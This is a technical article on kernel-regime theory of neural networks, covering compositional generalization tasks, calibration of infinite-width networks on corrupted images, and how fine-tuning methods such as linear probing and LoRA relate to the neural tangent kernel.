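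| Kernel | $S$ | $m$ for $p=1$ | $m$ for $p=2$ | $m$ for $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Random features | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Adding layers makes the problem worse. In a very deep ReLU network with random weights, nearly all the salience belongs to the full combination, and the model becomes a look-up table that gives no useful answer for new pairs.

The kernel treats the hidden numbers as unrelated, so the formula also implies that compression is the same whether the new numbers lie between the fully paired ones or beyond them. For example, training on all pairs that include −4 or 4 should produce the same compression as training on all pairs that include −2 or 2.

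### A shortcut through the context

Each input in the second task consists of a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three for each category, which makes 72 possible inputs. The test uses inputs whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1.

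A kernel model can solve this task in principle. The two features of a test input never occur together in training, but each occurs there with every context, so the model can store the correct answer as a value for the relevant context-feature pair.

It may not find this solution, because the context alone predicts the category better than chance in training. The hardest split leaves out all 18 inputs in which the features disagree in the tested way. In the other 18 inputs where the features disagree, context 1 always means category 1 and context 2 always means category 2. Where the features agree, the context matches the category half the time. Guessing from the context is therefore correct for 36 of the 54 training inputs and wrong for every test input. An intermediate split leaves out 8 inputs, which lowers this shortcut's training accuracy to 36 of 64. The easiest split leaves out 2,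 which makes the shortcut barely better than chance.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, each kernel model got either all or none of the test inputs right. On the hardest split, a model succeeded only if its kernel made pairs of parts salient enough relative to single parts. The other models relied on the context and memorized the training examples for which the context gave the wrong answer. The number of layers and the activation function could therefore determine whether accuracy was perfect or zero.

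### Tests with digits and photographs

For the image versions, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on joined MNIST digits, and ResNets and Vision Transformers on joined CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image had its own input channels, so two images could overlap exactly or be some number of pixels apart. The inputs included many different images of each class. Some classes look more alike than others, which the theory doesn't account for, so the researchers assigned classes to parts at random and repeated each experiment ten times.

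On new pairs in the sum task, the average predictions were compressed but still nearly linear in the true sums. The relationship was somewhat noisier for ResNets and Vision Transformers, which also did not fit the training pairs perfectly.

The distance between the digits also had the predicted effect. When two digits overlap, a convolutional filter responds to both at once, which should increase the salience of the pair. Measurements in a middle layer of the convolutional networks confirmed that single parts were more salient when the digits were further apart. At larger distances, predictions on new pairs were less compressed, while accuracy on familiar pairs did not change systematically. The effect was similar in ResNets but much weaker in Vision Transformers. Adding fully connected layers to the convolutional network made it worse on new pairs, as the theory suggests.

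Having more fully paired numbers also reduced the compression. The compression usually did not differ systematically between new numbers inside and outside the range of the fully paired ones, but it did at $p=4$. The networks trained on all pairs that included −2, −1, 1 or 2 had to extrapolate, and they compressed the sums more than those trained on all pairs that included −4, −3, 3 or 4. The formula gives the same $m$ for both.

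In the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance on the two easier splits and worse than chance on the hardest. Accuracy below chance indicates a systematic error, and a regression on the convolutional networks' outputs confirmed that they relied heavily on the context. When the digits were closer together, accuracy on the hardest split rose towards chance and accuracy on the easier splits fell.

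### Matching the kernel for other reasons

These networks were not in the kernel regime. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated $S$ from the convolutional networks' NTK before and after training on the sum task, and $S$ changed substantially. The theory predicted the direction of most effects but not their size. Networks with a higher initial $S$ generally compressed the sums less, but not by the amounts the formula predicted.

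A feature-learning network can match a kernel prediction without behaving like a kernel in general. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained small ReLU networks from tiny initial weights, which produces strong feature learning. In the context task, these networks solved the two easier splits but failed the hardest one because they used the context, as many kernel models do. Both kinds of learner can find this shortcut because it is in the data. The failure therefore helps predict what a network will do, but it is poor evidence about how the network learns.

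The sum task separates the two kinds of learner better. When only 0 was fully paired, the small networks compressed the sums, as a kernel would. When −4 and 4 were fully paired, the networks gave exactly the right sums for new pairs, whereas the kernel formula predicts compression by a factor of $2S$. When −2 and 2 were fully paired, the networks were exactly right for new numbers between −2 and 2, but not for numbers outside that range. Feature learning therefore removed the memorization leak for interpolation, even though the networks still computed their answers by adding one value per part.

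Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that a sum of values for familiar parts and combinations reproduced the image networks' outputs on the test inputs very well. This is weaker evidence than the compression. A network that solved the sum task perfectly would also pass this test, since the correct answer is itself a sum, but it would not show the compression.

Even the compression has another possible explanation. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of deep networks drift towards the average training label as inputs become less familiar. The average label in the sum task is zero, so this drift would also compress the sums, presumably by less when the network had trained on more pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not design their experiments to separate this explanation from the memorization leak.

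A mismatch with the formula does not prove feature learning, because the theory's assumption about similarity can also fail while the features stay fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld took 1,800 existing models trained to represent the shape and position of simple figures separately, and fitted new outputs to their frozen features. The results, averaged over random versions of each task, were still close to additive, but a higher $S$ did not go with a lower error on new combinations. The models probably represent neighbouring positions as similar, so similarity depends on more than the number of shared parts.

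### Tasks that no such kernel can solve

Success at a task that a fixed kernel of this kind cannot solve is a clearer sign of feature learning. Suppose six items belong to two hidden groups, with A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and a network must judge whether two items are in the same group. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. Every item is familiar and the grouping is arbitrary, unlike in same-different judgements on new symbols.

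On new pairs, a kernel model gives the first item a value $g$ and the second a value $h$, and a positive total means "same group". If the pairs (A,C), (D,F), (A,F) and (D,C) are all new, the correct answers require

$$g_A+h_C>0,\quad g_D+h_F>0,\quad g_A+h_F<0,\quad g_D+h_C<0 .$$

The first two left-hand sides have the same sum as the last two, and that sum would have to be both positive and negative. No choice of labels, width or depth avoids this contradiction as long as similarity depends only on the number of shared parts. The same restriction rules out multiplying two hidden numbers or deciding whether exactly one of two hidden statements is true.

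It also rules out success on a variant of the context task in which two cues stand for each context. During training, the network sees some features with only one of the two cues, and the test pairs those features with the other cue. To answer correctly, the network would have to treat the two cues as equivalent, but a kernel has no value stored for the new combination of cue and feature.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, small ReLU networks generalized in the group task with feature learning but not in the kernel regime. Training from tiny weights favours solutions with few distinct hidden units, so one unit handles several overlapping pairs. Its weights for A, B and C become identical, so it responds to the pair A and C as it does to the training pairs. A convolutional network on MNIST digits could also generalize in this task, but only if the digits were far enough apart, and not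 at all when they overlapped completely.

A kernel model can learn the similar-looking task of ranking, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) added an exception to this task. Nine items form a ranking in which each beats the next, except that the sixth also beats the fourth. The kernel model memorizes the exception, but this lowers the ranks of the items before the fourth and raises those of the items after the sixth. If the ridge is strong or the salience of pairs is high, the model wrongly predicts that the seventh item beats the third.

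Cheng and Lippl looked for this pattern in language models fine-tuned on rankings of items such as invented sports teams. When they trained only the output layer of one model, stronger regularization led to the predicted error on the third and seventh items, while accuracy on the first and third never fell below chance. Because the features were fixed, this test mainly checks the assumption about similarity. When they trained all the weights, adding more ordered items reduced accuracy more than lengthening the loop around the exception did, as predicted. They leave the analysis of feature-learning networks on this task to future work.

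### Calibration on corrupted images

Image networks also offer a test of a kernel prediction about confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested classifiers on images shifted by blur, noise and other corruption, and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew.

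Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, asked how infinitely wide networks would do. With random weights, such a network's outputs at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance is the deep version of the random-feature kernel. This makes the untrained network a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and one can update it on the training labels by Bayes' rule. For regression with label noise of variance $\lambda$, the average prediction is kernel ridge regression with ridge $\lambda$, and the variance is

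$$K(x,x) - k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

For classification, Adlam and colleagues drew samples from the updated distribution instead. They compared the results with those of finite networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with and without added fog. The table shows results for the convolutional versions. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

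| Test images | Accuracy, finite (%) | Accuracy, infinite (%) | Calibration error, finite | Calibration error, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 60.9 | 28.3 | 3.1 |
| Light fog | 56.1 | 59.0 | 27.1 | 4.2 |
| Heavy fog | 28.7 | 28.9 | 42.0 | 13.4 |

Under heavy fog, the finite and infinite networks were almost equally accurate, but the finite network was far more overconfident. Both were too confident on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The finite network's average confidence on these was 72%, and the infinite network's was 46%.

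A regression version did well on the full set of corruptions. At severe levels, the convolutional kernel had lower calibration error than every method in the 2019 benchmark, but Adlam and colleagues did not compare it with stronger methods published while they were writing. They saw similar trends with the NTK. Lee and colleagues, comparing finite and infinite networks, found that the random-feature kernel often performed better than the NTK.

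The infinite model in the fog comparison is wider than the finite network, and it also averages over all the functions that fit the data, while the finite network is a single trained function. Adlam and colleagues attribute the network's overconfidence partly to training. Repeating training from different random weights also gives a spread of predictions. Plenk and colleagues have since related this spread to Bayesian uncertainty for classifiers in the kernel regime.

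However, Bayesian averaging does not make finite networks robust. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used a very accurate but computationally intensive approximation to Bayesian inference in finite networks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44%, while the ordinarily trained network's was 69%.

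The cause is input directions that never vary in training. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, so the labels carry no information about the weights attached to them. Bayesian inference leaves these weights random, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them to zero. If noise then brightens the corners, the random weights affect the output. In a model that is linear in its weights, their contributions average to zero and only the uncertainty grows. The contributions do not cancel after a ReLU. If a ReLU unit's usual input is 1 and the corrupted pixels add a Gaussian contribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, its average output rises from 1 to about 1.76. Gaussian process regression is linear in its weights, so its average prediction avoids this problem, and its good results under corruption may not carry over to finite Bayesian networks.

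The kernel's uncertainty is not always reliable either. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that for common architectures the variance does not follow the density of the training data, and that finite Bayesian networks behave consistently with this. The bias-free ReLU kernel is an extreme example. Its similarities grow in proportion to an input's length, so the variance grows with the square of that length along any ray from the origin. With no label noise, the variance is zero at each training input and therefore along the whole ray through it, so the model would be completely certain even about points on that ray far beyond the training data.

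Adlam and colleagues also combined the two approaches by putting an infinitely wide network on top of the learned features of a pretrained one. Across all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, the median calibration error was 2.5 points, compared with 16 for an ordinary finite output stage. Good calibration on these features did not require infinite width, since a combination of standard corrections, including averaging several output stages and rescaling their confidence, reached 2.8 with the same median accuracy of 81.3%.

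Both sides of the 2020 comparison are now out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that larger and more accurate networks, including Vision Transformers, could stay well calibrated even under severe shifts, so overconfidence is not an inevitable result of finite width or feature learning. For kernels, *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for a pure kernel method at the time, by enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) builds random features into the attention layers of trained networks and reports reliable uncertainty estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an accuracy advantage of 7.3 percentage points at the highest severity. Other parts of such a network still learn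 features, so its results do not test the infinite-width theory.

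## Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Most people now start a new task with a network that has learned useful features from pretraining on a large dataset, and fine-tune it on a smaller one, instead of training from random weights. The kernel usually changes a lot when a network trains from scratch, but there is reason to expect less change in fine-tuning. A pretrained network may already give nearly the right outputs, and by Chizat and colleagues' criterion, lazy training is more likely when the outputs need to change little.

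The relevant kernel is the empirical NTK computed at the pretrained weights instead of random ones. It is built from gradients that reflect what the network learned in pretraining, so a network can stay in the kernel regime during fine-tuning and still benefit from learned features. This kernel also doesn't depend on the fine-tuning labels, which removes the main obstacle to using a learned kernel in Canatar and colleagues' error formula.

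### Kernel regression on language tasks

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this description on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They used a prompt to turn each task into filling in a blank, which makes it resemble pretraining. For example, they added "It was" and a blank to a film review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They proved that if an infinitely wide pretrained network would already solve the prompted task perfectly, then under some technical conditions fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime.

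Kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned network's performance. Fine-tuning met the criteria for kernel behaviour on eight tasks. Besides kernel regression solving the task, the criteria required the linearized network to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be less than 2.0. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and they are loose, since a kernel whose entries had all doubled would meet the last criterion.

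With 64 examples per class, the test accuracies (in percent) on six of the tasks were:

| Task | Fine-tuned network | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (the same, for other sentences) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
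| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The last four, along with a task on the polarity of short phrases, consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that poor prompts were the cause. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model very little information about the task. Prompts mattered on other tasks, where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with prompts but by up to 16 without them. The kernel could solve AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam left the kernel regime, probably because the most accurate runs used a large learning rate.

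### How fine-tuning distorts features

A small change in the features can still greatly increase error under a shift. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$. Pretraining supplies the feature matrix $B$, but the output layer $v$ is new and starts at random values or zero. Full fine-tuning trains both $B$ and $v$, while linear probing trains only $v$.

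With squared loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = -2\sum_i \big(y_i - v^\top Bx_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top .$$

The rows of every update to $B$ are linear combinations of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all of these inputs, the update leaves $Bu$ unchanged, while the features along the training directions change. The output layer adapts to the changed features but may receive the unchanged ones when the input is shifted.

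With very small steps, training keeps $BB^\top - vv^\top$ constant, so the output layer $v$ cannot change much unless $B$ does too. The network is accurate in the perpendicular directions only if $v$ comes close to the best output layer for the pretrained features. It usually starts far away, and by the time it gets close, the features along the training directions have moved and the network makes errors on those instead. Kumar and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound on the shifted error that holds throughout training, so early stopping doesn't help. The bound is positive if the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't span.

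As a two-dimensional example, let the target be $x_1+x_2$, let the pretrained feature be exactly $x_1+x_2$, and let every training input have $x_2=0$. The network is $f = v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, with $b_1=b_2=1$ at the start. Linear probing gives $v=1$, which matches the target on all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ leaves $b_2$ unchanged and keeps $b_1^2-v^2=1$, so it stops at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$, where $vb_1=1$. The resulting network fits the training line exactly, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 0.79 instead of 1.

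We can also fine-tune the linearization of this network, which amounts to kernel regression with its empirical NTK:

| Starting value of $v$ | Coefficient on $x_2$, full fine-tuning | Coefficient on $x_2$, linearized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 (after linear probing) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.80 |

When $v$ starts at 2, the kernel description is nearly right. Most of the error comes from a bad starting function that training barely corrects at inputs off the line. When $v$ starts at 0, the kernel description accounts for none of the error, because the error comes from the change in $b_1$. In every row, the network and its linearization agree exactly on matched inputs, so no test on matched inputs could distinguish these cases.

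Kumar and colleagues also proved that as the pretrained features get closer to perfect, the shifted error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has the lower matched error because it can correct them. This suggests a two-stage method: linear probing first, then full fine-tuning from the output layer it finds. They also proved that with perfect features, the shifted error stays at zero in the second stage, since there is nothing to correct. This is little evidence about realistic cases, because linear probing alone would do just as well with perfect features.

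### Ten shifts in image classification

The experiments are more persuasive. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNets and a Vision Transformer on six image datasets and tested them on ten shifted datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the DomainNet models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

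| | Matched, average | Shifted, average | CIFAR-10.1 | DomainNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.7 | 79.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 92.3 | 55.5 |
| Two-stage method | 85.7 | 68.9 | 93.5 | 80.7 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and a similar remake of the ImageNet test set, where the shift is small. Feature quality also mattered, as the theory predicts. With features from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%. The average for full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when the stopping time and learning rate were chosen on the shifted test data, which is not possible in practice.

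The direct evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In the linear theory, features change along the training directions but not in perpendicular ones. In the network trained on animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of matched images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The matched features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, and photographs of different species are far from perpendicular. The two-stage method moved both kinds of features by about 0.001, which fits the theory much better.

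### Why probing first keeps the features still

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the argument to nonlinear networks by assuming that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime and treating it as a single step. For a classifier with features $\phi(x)$ and output weights $V$, the empirical NTK is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')+1\big)I \;+\; V\,\Theta_\phi(x,x')\,V^\top ,$$

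where $\Theta_\phi$ is the NTK of the features. The first term comes from training the output layer and the second from training the features. For linear features, the analysis recovers the earlier lemma that features perpendicular to the training inputs don't change.

The output weights $V$ appear twice in the second term, but only once in the formula for how far the features move. So if $V$ is ten times as large, the features need to move only a tenth as far to produce the same change in the outputs. Linear probing with cross-entropy makes $V$ much larger, because the loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. On CB, a small task about whether one statement follows from another, probing raised the norm of $V$ from 0.95 to 24.8, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.96. The earlier explanation for the two-stage method was that probing brings the predictions closer to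 the labels, leaving less to correct. The larger output weights are a second reason, and both should also bring fine-tuning closer to the kernel regime by Chizat and colleagues' criterion.

Kernel regression results support this account on matched data. On CB, regression with the empirical NTK reached 86.3% test accuracy when the kernel was computed after linear probing and 79.8% when it was computed with a new output layer. The fine-tuned networks ranked the same way, at 84.6% and 81.4%, though the test set has only 57 examples. A large output layer also makes a classifier overconfident. On another task, the two-stage method's largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points, and rescaling the outputs reduced it to 14.

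### How much feature learning, and at which stage

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks whose features evolve during both pretraining and downstream training. The parameter $\gamma_1$ sets the strength of feature learning in pretraining, and $\gamma_2$ sets it in the downstream task. As $\gamma_2$ tends to zero, downstream training becomes kernel regression with the kernel that pretraining produced.

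The two-layer linear case has a simple solution. Suppose both tasks have linear targets, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and pretraining has unlimited data. The pretrained kernel then has a spike along the source target, of strength $\chi = \sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between the two targets, and $\nu<1$ the number of downstream examples per input dimension. After rearrangement, the downstream error relative to the target's variance is

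$$(1-\nu)\left[1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right].$$

Training from scratch in the kernel regime gives an error of $1-\nu$, so pretraining lowers the error whenever the targets have any alignment. With $\nu=0.5$ and $\chi=8$, the error after fine-tuning is 0.02 for identical targets, 0.38 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.5 for unrelated targets.

The kernel in Lauditi and colleagues' analysis is fixed before the downstream data arrive, so we can put it into the formula for shifted error, although they didn't study covariate shift themselves. When the pretraining and downstream targets are identical, quadrupling the test variance of all the irrelevant directions raises the error from 0.02 to 0.05. Without pretraining, the same shift raises it from 0.5 to 1.25. Pretraining makes the shifted error 25 times smaller in this example, but the shift multiplies the error by 2.5 in both cases.

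Limited pretraining data can reverse the benefit, because the kernel also gains a spike along a noise direction. In the extreme case, very strong feature learning in pretraining leaves only one feature. If pretraining had 0.3 examples per dimension and the noise is unrelated to the downstream target, the downstream error is then at least 0.7, however much downstream data there is. Even with plentiful pretraining data, a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.36 that more downstream examples cannot reduce, so training from scratch is better once there are more than 0.64 of them per dimension. The single feature is an extreme form of the loss of diversity that Zhang and Bottou found in image networks.

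Downstream feature learning helped most when downstream data was scarce. In a two-layer ReLU network pretrained on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and then trained on 200 images from two others, pretraining lowered the test loss at every value of $\gamma_2$ tested. When the target changed from linear to quadratic, a larger $\gamma_2$ sped up early progress but made the network forget more of the source task, so an intermediate value was best. Pretraining on a complicated polynomial gave no benefit on a simpler one. These tests change the task between stages but draw the test inputs from the downstream distribution, so they don't show how $\gamma_2$ affects error under covariate shift.

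### Low-rank updates and larger models

Practitioners often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. One starts at random values and the other at zero, so the initial gradient for the matrix that starts at zero is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections to enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, so if full fine-tuning is in the kernel regime, LoRA should be too.

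In a linear model, Tomihari and Sato found that LoRA multiplies the feature part of the kernel by a constant and leaves the output-layer part unchanged. This changes the ridgeless fit, whereas rescaling the whole kernel would not. On the CB dataset, the feature part accounted for about 20% of the initial change in outputs under full fine-tuning and 0.04% under LoRA. Under the initial kernel, LoRA with a new output layer should therefore begin almost like linear probing. After a stage of linear probing, the feature part dominated under both methods.

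*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) cites a result by Jang and colleagues (2024) that the linearized problem with $N$ examples and one output has a solution whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2\le N$. For 10,000 examples, this guarantees a solution of rank at most 140, whereas the LoRA experiments described here used ranks of 4 or 8. Ranks this small may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

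Penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights can also push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime, and is one of the two conditions that restore that regime in Plenk and colleagues' theorem. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this penalty in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Using LoRA on RoBERTa-base, they compared the outputs of the fine-tuned network with those of its linearization. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. On film reviews the gap fell from 2.79 to 2.30, but a weak penalty widened it to 3.40. Their own theorem bounds the gap only at the training inputs, so it doesn't show whether the network stays close to its linearization on shifted inputs.

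For larger models, the evidence is less direct. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and found that the average weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They take this as support for the kernel regime, though they describe their NTK analysis as a guide to design rather than an exact account of training. The analysis predicts that later positions in a text carry the richest training signal in models that read from left to right. Backpropagating through only the last few hundred positions in such models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all their tests.

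However, small weight changes are weak evidence that the kernel stayed fixed. In a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the hidden size of this model, and entries of standard deviation 1/64, a rank-one update can change every entry by only 1/4,096, or 1.6% of that standard deviation. The same update can change the output for one input direction by a vector as long as the original output. Ruling out such a change requires measuring the kernel or the features.

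Shifted inputs have received much less attention than matched ones. Malladi and colleagues evaluated the kernel on each task's own test set, and the kernel regression on CB also used matched inputs. There seems to be no direct comparison between the kernel's error on shifted inputs and a fine-tuned language model's. In the closest experiment, Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and measured how far the features moved on film reviews. They multiplied the output layer by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning, and larger output layers almost always led to smaller feature changes, as the kernel analysis predicts. They also report that the two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning on shifted text, but this compares two training methods and doesn't test the kernel's own predictions.
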